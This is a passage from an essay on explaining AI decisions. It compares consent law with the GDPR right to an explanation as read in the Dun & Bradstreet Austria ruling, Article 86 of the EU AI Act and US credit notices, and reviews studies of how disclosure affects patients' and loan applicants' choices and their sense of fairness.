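A surgeon has to mention the risk of paralysis before the operation, while the patient can still refuse it. All three standards from consent law assume that disclosure comes before the person's choice, and they define what must be disclosed by which facts would matter to that choice. Most explanations of AI decisions come after someone else has chosen. For example, the explanation in a refusal letter reaches the applicant after the lender has decided.

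Some uses of AI do fit the medical pattern. The man with prostate cancer has not yet chosen between surgery and surveillance, so what his doctor tells him about the AI can still affect what happens to him. The loan applicant fits the pattern less easily, because she hears nothing until the formula has rejected her application.

### The choices that remain

She can still contest the refusal, have the lender correct its data, change her circumstances and apply again, or go to another lender. Materiality applies to her case if we tie it to these choices, so that a fact is material if a reasonable person in her position would probably find it significant in deciding what to do next.

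She needs different facts for each choice. To contest the refusal, she needs to know what the lender counted against her. To correct the data, she needs to see the entry and learn where it came from. For recourse, she needs an amount or a date, such as the income that would have been enough or the month when the missed payment stops counting. To decide whether to go elsewhere, she needs to know whether other lenders would reach the same result. If the missed payment comes from a credit agency's file, every lender that buys the file will see it, and she should deal with it before applying anywhere. If this lender puts unusual weight on time in the job, another might approve her.

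An explanation can also come too late to be material. Suppose she wanted the loan for a particular house, and the seller accepts another offer before the lender explains the refusal. She can still use the explanation to correct her file, but not to get the house.

Deciders can provide some of this information earlier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect someone's data, and again when that person later asks for access to it. When it collects the data, a lender cannot yet say how the application will turn out, so it can only describe what it counts and what score it requires. That would have been enough for Ben, the applicant whose income will rise to 54,000 next month, to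 wait a month and avoid the refusal.

### Where the comparison fails

A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent generally commits a wrong, even if the operation succeeds, but a lender does not need an applicant's agreement to refuse her a loan. Explaining a bad refusal therefore cannot justify it in the way that valid consent can justify a risky operation, so the lender still has to defend the decision itself.

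The causation test also fits badly, because a duty to explain should not depend on proof that the explanation would have reversed the decision. Suppose another applicant has Ana's file, including the false missed payment, but earns only 30,000. She scores 400 + 90 + 30 − 40 = 480. Without the false entry she would have scored 520, and the lender would still have refused her. The entry matters to her next application, though, because she needs another 70 points with it on file and only 30 without it. A court that borrowed the causation test might nevertheless conclude that hiding the entry made no difference.

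A person may have nothing to contest and no other option to pursue if, for example, she applied to a scheme that has since closed and accepts that her data were correct. A test based on her remaining choices would not entitle her to an explanation. She might still deserve one, but the argument would have to rest on the legitimacy of power, as Lazar's does, or on what justifying a decision involves, as Dishaw's does.

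The information is also different, because a surgeon describes possible outcomes and an explanation describes how a decision was actually made. The person who receives the explanation usually can't check it. An Austrian credit agency, for example, gave a customer an explanation that did not fit the facts.

### A phone contract at ten euros a month

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to give or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

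The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency gave her no further information, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, this time in Vienna's administrative court.

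More seriously, that court noticed that the information the agency had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court asked the EU's judges what the GDPR entitled her to, and whether she had to be able to check that the information she was given was true.

The agency had not itself refused the contract. But in a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same EU court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A firm that only supplies scores can therefore legally count as making a decision and have its own duty to explain it.

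In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system worked and of the result it produced. The judges derived this from the right to contest automated decisions, because people need to understand the reasons for a decision to contest it properly. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used.

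The judges ruled that a company cannot do this just by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more. The agency would have had to give CK her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. It would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether its account was accurate. Most people could do little with all this information, but it would have allowed a check that a counterfactual does not, since a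 company that misdescribes its procedure can also supply a false counterfactual.

The judges addressed accuracy in other ways. CK has a separate right to see the data the agency holds about her, including the profile it prepared for the phone operator. If that profile differs from the result of "equal weighting", the agency has to explain the difference. It cannot satisfy the law by describing a calculation that did not produce the refusal.

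The judges also ruled that if the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. An official can then check the explanation against the formula, even when the customer may not see the formula. The judges found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

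The ruling sent the case back to Vienna more than five years after the Austrian court first decided in CK's favour. By then an explanation might still have helped her correct a file, but it would probably have been little help in getting that phone contract.

### Which standard the judgment resembles

The judgment is closest to the reasonable-person standard, except that the person is deciding whether to contest a decision rather than whether to accept treatment. A credit agency could not defend its explanation by pointing to common practice among agencies. The judges also did not ask what CK in particular cared about. Her explanation must concern her own data, but another customer with the same data could receive the same letter, even if that customer had different plans or worries.

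Unlike the plaintiff in *Canterbury*, CK did not have to prove an injury, or that she would have acted differently with better information. The GDPR also requires more than the reasonable effort to convey information that suffices under American consent law. The Court of Justice treats intelligibility as part of the explanation, so an accurate letter that an ordinary customer cannot follow is not enough.

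The older guidance that the judges drew on was less demanding in places. European data protection authorities had advised companies to say which categories of data they use, why those data are relevant and how a profile affects the decision. For a lender that relies on credit scores, they also suggested explaining that scoring supports fair and responsible lending and that the method is regularly tested. These last two items are system-level information, which might reassure a customer but would not tell Ana that her file contains a false entry.

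### What legal experts made of sample explanations

Computer scientists have built many tools that generate explanations, but it is unclear whether their output would satisfy these rules. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) sought lawyers' views by showing people who work on AI and law several kinds of explanation for credit decisions made by an imaginary bank's opaque model. Some were feature attributions, and others were contrastive explanations, which point to a similar case that the model decided differently and so work much like counterfactuals. The researchers collected nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

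The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the affected person exercise her rights. The Court of Justice reasoned the same way when it derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision.

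The researchers picked this small group for its expertise, so the study cannot show how common these opinions are among lawyers or how a judge would rule. It also tested particular displays, and a clearer layout might have done better. Still, if specialists in AI and law struggled with these explanations, a refused applicant will probably struggle too. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further and argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring. It proposes "justifiable AI" instead and recommends that lawyers read the word "explanation" broadly.

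### European law in December 2026

The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, could narrow the right that CK won. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would replace the general ban on fully automated decisions with conditional permission. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. Companies would also have more grounds to refuse access requests or charge for them, which matters because CK's right to an explanation is part of her right of access.

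EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped the change to automated decisions. The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that they now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they finish, the present GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling apply.

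Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to cover more decisions than the GDPR right that CK used. That right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes on the basis of an AI system's output. A recital in the Act's introduction, as reproduced by Springlex, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output and states that the explanation should help people exercise their rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A loan applicant refused by a formula without human review would therefore rely on the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter most to an applicant refused by a loan officer who had read the score.

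Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. A system that recommends cancer surgery would normally count as high-risk, if at all, because of the EU's rules on medical devices, which appear in a different annex. The man with prostate cancer would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86, however much his doctor relied on the AI.

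Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, which remains the Act's general starting date for provisions without a date of their own, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. The amendments of July 2026 did not delay Article 86, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III.

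Article 86 probably gives people little in practice before 2 December 2027. The article that makes a listed system "high-risk" is among the postponed provisions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the later timetable. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, so nobody needs the postponed article to see that the list includes credit scoring.

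A transitional rule is harder to get around. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed chapter takes effect in December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every scoring system in use in December 2026 from Article 86 for now, and a lender that never redesigned its formula might stay exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

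A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The recital that explains it is mostly about sparing providers new requirements and certification, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise describes it as relief from the obligations for high-risk systems. Neither purpose requires taking a remedy away from refused applicants. But an applicant refused by a lender this month would be unwise to rely on that argument succeeding.

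### Telling patients beforehand

Italy opted for disclosure before the patient chooses. Its Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, gives patients the right to know about the use of AI in their care and leaves the medical decision to the doctor. This is much closer to consent law than to the GDPR ruling. Before choosing surgery, the man with prostate cancer could learn that his doctor had used an AI, ask about it, and take its role into account. But the right concerns the use of AI, so he could be told this without learning why the system recommended surgery for him.

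The Italian right also does not depend on materiality. It applies equally to a system that recommends removing a man's prostate and one that tidies his doctor's notes. This avoids arguments about what a reasonable patient would want to know, but it risks producing the long, uninformative notices that Mello and her colleagues want to prevent.

American states have mostly passed narrower rules, such as the Texas statute on AI in diagnosis. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label messages about a patient's clinical condition if generative AI wrote them, and to say how the patient can reach a human. A facility does not have to add the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This rule probably does not cover the prostate case, because the man's own doctor gave him the advice in person.

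California has also adopted privacy rules that apply both before and after a decision. They cover businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and health care. These businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using the technology on them, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology reached its result in their case. The opt-out gives people some of the control that consent gives and explanation alone does not, because they can decline to have a machine make the decision, though they cannot block a refusal. Borrowers benefit less, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

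### American refusal notices

Federal credit law therefore remains the main source of explanations for refused borrowers in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. These duties still apply even though the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on AI, because the circular only explained how they applied to complex algorithms.

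These rules are broader than the European ones in some ways. They apply whether a formula, an employee or both made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether the process was fully automated. People also usually get the information without asking for it, which helps those who don't suspect a mistake. But the notice can contain very little detail, since it doesn't have to include what would have been enough for a different decision.

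A second federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit agency's report to name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Ana could find her false missed payment this way even if the refusal letter did not mention it, but only if it came from the agency's report and not from the lender's own records.

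### The loan applicant's letter

The table compares what the rules offer an applicant whom the formula refuses without human review.

| Rule | When she is informed | What she can learn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet* | In general terms when the lender collects her data, and in detail if she asks later | Her recorded data, which of them the lender used, and how the result came about | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
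| AI Act, Article 86 | After the decision, if she asks | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force, but unlikely to help before December 2027, and secondary to the GDPR in her case |
| US credit law | After the refusal, usually by notice | The principal reasons | In force, without the 2022 circular |

Suppose a European lender answers Ana's request by saying only that she would have passed with an income of 53,334. This counterfactual is true, and the Court of Justice accepted that a counterfactual might suffice. But it covers only one of the three inputs, and the court also required that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A safer letter would list her income, her three years in the job and the missed payment, and say what change in each would have led to approval. Ana would then see the false entry and could ask the lender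 to correct it.

The letter could not copy Dun & Bradstreet's approach either. If the lender said that it gave all three inputs equal weight, Ana would not know what that meant, since they are measured in different units (thousands, years and missed payments). If the lender added that her score was 560, which is above the pass mark, it would have to explain how the actual calculation produced 510.

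An American lender could write a much shorter letter that named only Ana's time in her job. But she does worse on all three inputs than the people who only just passed, so listing all three would be accurate and add only a few words.

A European lender might reasonably object that the fuller letter reveals its formula, because the formula has so few inputs. If the letter states Ana's score of 510 and her new score after each change, she can work out every weight. Removing one missed payment adds 40 points, so each missed payment subtracts 40. Four more years add 40, so each year adds 10. Another 13,334 in income adds 40.002, so each thousand adds 3. Subtracting the points for her own inputs from 510 then gives the starting figure of 400. Under the judgment, the lender would have to show the formula to the authority or a court, which would decide what to disclose to her. The authority could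 allow the lender to leave out the scores and state only the changes. That would make the weights harder to work out but still tell Ana what she needs.

A loan applicant in Europe would have a weaker claim to an explanation if a loan officer had read her score and then refused her himself. The lender could argue that the decision was no longer fully automated, and she would have to show that the officer relied so heavily on the score that the scoring itself counted as the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover her without that argument, but it probably doesn't apply yet.

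## What information changes people's choices beforehand

A fact can matter to a patient without changing the patient's choice. In informed consent cases, courts therefore consider whether an undisclosed risk was material and, under the causation test, whether the patient would have chosen differently if told about it. Researchers can study a similar question with experiments. Most of the evidence on choices made beforehand comes from medicine, because a loan applicant usually hears the lender's reasons only after the refusal.

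### The causation test

In *Reimagining Informed Consent*, Koch (2024) divides the causation test into "decision-causation", meaning that disclosure would have led to a different decision, and "injury-causation", meaning that the treatment caused the harm. Courts disagree about how to establish decision-causation.

Under the individual version, the jury decides whether this patient would have refused. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, the D.C. Circuit rejected that version because the patient has to answer a hypothetical question after being injured. The judges thought the answer was hardly more than a guess, and that relying on it would expose doctors to the patient's "hindsight and bitterness". They preferred an objective version, in which the jury considers what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. The patient may still testify, but the testimony does not settle the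 matter.

Koch reports that almost every American state now uses the objective version, based on what a prudent person would have decided. Oklahoma is an exception. Its courts ask what the actual patient would have decided, as the UK Supreme Court did in Nadine Montgomery's case. The two versions can give different results when a patient has unusual views, such as a distrust of computers that a prudent person would not share.

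Information can be material and still fail both versions. Suppose the man with prostate cancer rates surgery at 80 out of 100 and surveillance at 50, then lowers surgery to 60 when he learns that his doctor relied on an AI. The news cuts surgery's lead from 30 points to 10, so it clearly matters to him, but he still chooses surgery.

The test also leaves out good news. If the doctor doesn't mention that the AI outperforms specialists, she omits a reason to have the operation. A patient who accepted the operation anyway cannot claim that the omission led him to accept it. The test makes sense for deciding whether to award damages for an injury, but it works poorly for deciding what to tell a patient. In 1985 the law professor Marjorie Shultz proposed that the law protect a patient's interest in choosing separately from physical injury. According to Koch, courts and legislatures largely ignored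 the idea.

### Choosing between two visits for a rash

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

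All the visits used AI and cost the same. The researchers randomly varied how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, and what the patient learned about the training data. They also varied whether the AI had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or certification from either the local hospital or the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical centre.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the probability of choosing it |
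|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +0.119 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +0.111 |
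| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +0.078 |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information about the data | No significant change |

A change of 0.184 means that people chose visits with a clinician 18.4 percentage points more often than visits without one. About half the visits included a clinician and people had to choose one visit from each pair, so the rates were roughly 59% and 41%. The trust ratings followed almost the same pattern.

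Accuracy had the largest effect partly because the accuracy levels in the study varied so widely. If they had ranged only from "as good as a specialist" to "better than a specialist", the effect would have been only about 0.077, less than half that of a clinician's presence. The figures are also averages over all the other features, so they do not show how much FDA approval adds once people know that the AI outperforms specialists.

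The result for skewed training data is harder to interpret. People may have assumed the worst when they heard nothing about the data, in which case they learned nothing new from the disclosure. They may also have failed to see why the data mattered for a rash, although the researchers chose a skin condition partly because diagnostic accuracy can differ between skin tones. Women's preferences did not differ significantly from men's, even though the skewed data contained too few women. These results do not show that a hospital may keep quiet about such data, because an average over 3,000 people is little evidence of what matters to a group with a good reason to care, such as the African-American women in Cohen's breast cancer example.

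Every item in the table is system-level information. Nobody learned why the AI had diagnosed psoriasis rather than scabies, so the experiment cannot show whether such an explanation would have mattered more or less than accuracy. It also cannot show how many people would avoid AI altogether, because every visit included it.

### AI that doctors can trace

Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to testing explanation in a German experiment, *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*. They gave 3,030 adults two descriptions of an AI in a municipal hospital, one about diagnosis and one about planning treatment. They randomly varied how often the AI erred compared with doctors, what it cost, whether it decided alone, and whether doctors could trace its decisions. Participants rated their support from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), and the averages were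 slightly negative, at 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment.

For diagnosis, people rated an AI that erred more often than doctors 0.78 points closer to rejection than one that erred equally often, and an AI that erred less often 0.70 points closer to full support. They rated an AI that doctors could not trace and nobody monitored 0.86 points closer to rejection than one that doctors could trace and the hospital constantly monitored. Partial traceability and occasional monitoring lowered the rating by only 0.18 points. Letting the AI decide alone lowered it by 0.41 points.

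These results suggest that people want someone to be able to follow what the AI does, but do not show that they want an explanation themselves. The traceability in the descriptions was for doctors, not patients. The descriptions also combined traceability with monitoring, so participants who disliked the untraceable system may have objected mainly to the lack of supervision. Differences in error rates explained up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, and differences in traceability and monitoring explained up to 4%. All four features together explained less than 17%, so people who read the same description still disagreed a great deal.

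Kühne and colleagues also summarise a Danish experiment by Ploug and colleagues that measured choices. About 1,000 adults chose between three imaginary hospitals that used AI. The most important feature was whether doctors had final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether the AI was explainable and whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. Accuracy was one of the six features but was not in the top three. This conflicts with the American result, perhaps because the two experiments offered different ranges of accuracy or because Danes and Americans want different things from a hospital. The Danish experiment is direct evidence that promising explainability can affect a choice, but participants learned only that a system was explainable and never received an explanation.

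### Learning that AI wrote the message

Patients may also react to being told that AI was involved. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this, run in late 2023 with the patient advisory committee of Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Of the committee's 2,511 members, 1,455 took part. They read replies to imaginary patients who had asked about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect or a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, drafted the others, which doctors then edited minimally. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as AI-written, as human-written or not at all, so some of the labels were false.

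Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale of satisfaction, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But regardless of who had actually written a reply, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when it was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, and 0.09 points lower than when it had no label. 78% of participants were satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written, compared with 82% for those labelled as human-written and 81% for unlabelled ones. The effect of the label did not detectably depend on how serious the topic was.

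These small differences are somewhat reassuring for a hospital that fears disclosure will upset its patients. They are weaker evidence about consent, because participants had nothing to accept or refuse. The similar ratings for unlabelled and human-labelled replies may be more important. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless they are told otherwise. If so, patients will wrongly believe that a human wrote the AI's messages unless the hospital tells them.

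Then 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing the AI. The most popular, which a third of them put first, stated that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording would overstate the doctor's role if an AI drafted the message and the doctor barely changed it. Patients' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how a hospital should word its disclosure.

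### What patients say they want to know

Researchers get a much longer list when they ask patients directly. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Minteer and colleagues held three written online discussions with 42 American patients in late 2022. The patients considered four AI tools: a smartwatch that monitors heart rhythm, a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs, a system that monitors patients after a heart attack, and one that estimates the risk of sepsis after surgery.

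Participants wanted to know what a tool was for, who made it, how well it had performed, what data its developers had used, what its limitations were and who supervised it. They also asked whether anyone would share or sell their data and how much the AI would cost them. Twenty-eight of the 42 thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care. Thirty-one thought it important that a doctor or other provider explain how an AI result had led to a decision about them, which is close to a request for an individual explanation. Many would accept less information when the stakes were low. One participant did not need to hear about AI that schedules appointments.

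The patients disagreed more about permission than about information. Some wanted to consent each time an AI analysed their data, others would sign one general form, and one "could not care less". The group was small and well educated, with at least 34 members holding a bachelor's degree or higher, so its percentages do not apply to patients in general. Its answers are better evidence of the range of things patients might ask about.

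Some of these wishes match the choices people made in the rash experiment. Patients asked about performance and human oversight, and both had large effects on those choices. The match is weaker for training data, because good news about the data affected choices but bad news did not. The experiment kept the cost the same and did not include the manufacturer, data sharing, or the explanation that 31 of Stroud's 42 patients considered important. People may want such an explanation for reasons largely unrelated to accepting or refusing care, such as respect or knowing whom to contact if something goes wrong.

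### What happens with real treatment decisions

The choice in the rash experiment was easier than a real one, because people saw six facts side by side in a table and had no actual rash. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that preferences in online surveys may not match behaviour, and that patients rarely get this kind of information in practice. A real patient's doctor may also recommend one of the options. Bracic and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Robertson and colleagues in which people were substantially more likely to choose AI if a primary care doctor nudged them towards it.

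Ordinary medicine offers better evidence on how real patients respond to fuller information. Researchers have tested many decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the benefits and harms of each of a patient's options and help the patient work out which of these matter most to them. The medical research organisation Cochrane publishes the main review of them. Its latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions.

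Decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 compared with usual care. Patients who used them were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also probably about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the evidence for this is less certain. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did. Using an aid during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer, but using one beforehand made no clear difference.

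Patients who understand their options better are not consistently more or less likely to choose treatment. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review reported that decision aids reduced the number of patients choosing major elective surgery by about a fifth, based on 15 studies. But Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, combined 58 trials of 14,981 adults and found no overall effect. If 50 out of 100 patients would otherwise choose surgery, about 40 would do so with an aid according to the older estimate, and 48 or 49 according to the newer one. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect varied with the type of surgery, and they had some concerns about bias in most of the trials.

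An unchanged total can also hide individual patients changing their choices. Suppose 50 out of 100 men choose surgery without a decision aid. If they had all used one, ten of those 50 might have switched to surveillance because they understood the risk of incontinence, while ten of the others switched to surgery because they understood how closely doctors would monitor them under surveillance. The trial would still count 50 operations, although the information had changed 20 decisions. A court that relied on the total might conclude that the information made no difference.

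Research on cancer screening is also mixed. In a trial described in *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum*, one group received a decision tool as part of a primary care visit. Six months later, 37.7% of that group had been screened for lung cancer, compared with 21.1% of the control group. Other trials found no difference, and in some cases details about false alarms and the small benefit of screening led patients to opt out.

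Some measures change people's behaviour without informing them. Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, combined trials of ways to encourage cancer screening in rich countries with universal health care. Paper decision aids improved knowledge and informed choice, but were not among the measures that significantly increased attendance. Including a fixed appointment in the invitation raised the odds of attending by 88%, and having the patient's own doctor sign the letter raised them by 35%. Most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias. A fixed appointment gives a patient no information about whether screening is worthwhile, yet we would rank it above a decision aid if we judged information only by its effect on behaviour.

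### Koch's case for testing understanding

Koch argues that the law should pay more attention to whether patients understand what doctors tell them. She thinks doctors who fear lawsuits disclose too much, which makes it hard for patients to tell serious risks from trivial ones. She cites a study in which patients remembered only 26.5% of the risks twenty minutes after the consent process. In another study, 61% of cataract patients did not know what a cataract was and 43% thought the surgery carried no risk, even though they had discussed the operation and received written information.

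Koch would therefore add a requirement to informed consent law. A doctor would breach the duty if the particular patient did not understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, even if the doctor had mentioned them all. Doctors would have to check and record each patient's understanding at the time of the decision. One method is to ask patients to repeat the information in their own words. Koch would keep the reasonable-person standard for deciding what to disclose, because courts can apply it more easily. She would not necessarily replace the objective causation test.

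A record made at the time would partly answer Hall's objection that courts can hardly reconstruct what went on in a patient's mind. But Koch prefers to ask whether the patient understood, not whether the doctor tried to ensure it. Under that test, a doctor who patiently explained a risk three times could still be liable if the patient didn't understand it. The bioethicist Gopal Sreenivasan, whom Koch cites, argues that understanding is the aim of disclosure but need not be the minimum standard. The studies of memory also overstate the problem somewhat, because a patient can understand a risk, make a sensible decision and then forget the details.

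Koch's proposal would not by itself require a doctor to mention AI. The man with prostate cancer could understand the risks, benefits and alternatives of surgery without knowing how his doctor reached her advice. The proposal would matter more once she had a duty to tell him that she had used AI. If she said that the system was more accurate than a specialist, she might have to check that he did not think it was certain to be right about him. The rash experiment measured how people responded to phrases like that, not whether they understood them.

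### What this means for the three standards

The professional-practice standard makes the least use of this evidence. Accuracy had the largest effect on choices in the rash experiment, but under this standard that finding would count only once the profession had accepted it. The trials of decision aids show that patients can learn a good deal from material they read beforehand, adding little to consultation time. This suggests that explaining AI need not fill the whole appointment, as doctors worry it would, though none of these trials involved explaining an AI system.

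The experiments are most useful for the reasonable-person standard if a reasonable person means a typical one. They support telling patients how accurate a system is, whether a clinician is involved and who has approved it, which is close to what Mello, Char and Xu want hospitals to disclose. They are less useful on the normative reading, because skewed training data can be relevant to a patient who is underrepresented in the data even if a typical person doesn't care about the skew.

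The decision aids are the best evidence for the particular-person standard. They helped patients choose in line with their own values, even though the choices did not all change in the same direction. The disagreements among Stroud's patients also support the standard, because no single notice would have satisfied both the person who wanted to consent every time and the person who did not care.

Information about a system's accuracy and approval clearly affects people's choices. But the studies that found this did not offer anyone an individual explanation, so they have not shown that patients would value one less than system-level information, or that system-level information is enough. A fairer test would give real patients the same facts about a system's accuracy, explain the recommendation to only half of them, and compare what they understood and chose.

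The evidence is also relevant to the version of the prostate case in which the AI recommended surveillance and the doctor overruled it without telling the patient. Most of Stroud and colleagues' participants would not have thought less of a doctor for disagreeing with an AI, and some would have thought more of her. But some would have wanted reassurance and might have sought a second opinion. If the patient could show that he would have sought one, and that the second doctor would have persuaded him to choose surveillance, he would have an argument under the individual version of the causation test. Under the objective version, he would have to show that a prudent patient would also have turned down the surgery.

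## What explanations change after a decision

An explanation given after a refusal might make the refusal seem fairer, lead the person to act on it, or get the decision changed. It can have one of these effects without the others. Ana, for example, might find a considerate letter about her income fair and never contest the missed payment wrongly recorded on her file. Researchers know most about perceived fairness, which they can measure with a questionnaire, and much less about what people do afterwards.

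### How fair the decision seems

Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues compared four ways of explaining automated decisions that had gone against someone, such as a rejected loan application or a car insurance premium above the lowest rate, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. The explanations listed how much each input had counted, stated what would have had to be different for another outcome (a counterfactual explanation), described a similar past customer, or gave the success rates of people of the same age, sex or experience. In one experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how just they considered the decisions. In another, 65 people saw all four styles for the same decision, and the style did affect their ratings. The description of a similar customer did consistently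 worse than the counterfactual explanation.

Most refused applicants get one letter from one lender, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. Someone who applies to several lenders and compares their letters is more like a participant in the second. The researchers also interviewed 19 people. Some objected to any judgment based on other people's records. Another person approved of a lender that rejected an applicant but told him what would have been enough to be accepted, and yet another dismissed statistics about women's bank accounts because nobody could do anything with them.

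In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions, varying whether there was an explanation, a way to contest the decision, and human oversight. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information, while a way to contest improved their opinion of the procedure. Both opinions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. In the rash experiment, by contrast, a clinician's presence strongly affected which visit people chose. Patients may want a clinician for reasons that do not apply to an employee who supervises a loan formula.

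Henning and Langenbach ran the largest of these experiments for *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). They showed 4,250 adults in Germany official letters about three requests: an asylum seeker's transfer to a centre near his sister, a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and admission to a master's programme. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale.

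The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the shortest version told the mother only that the authority could not offer her a place. A second added that places were allocated under the "applicable regulations". A third instead gave the general criteria, such as the centres' capacity and the date the child needed a place. The last two gave the criteria and a sentence about her case. One explained that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

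| Reasons in the letter | Rise in perceived fairness, official's decision | Rise in perceived fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
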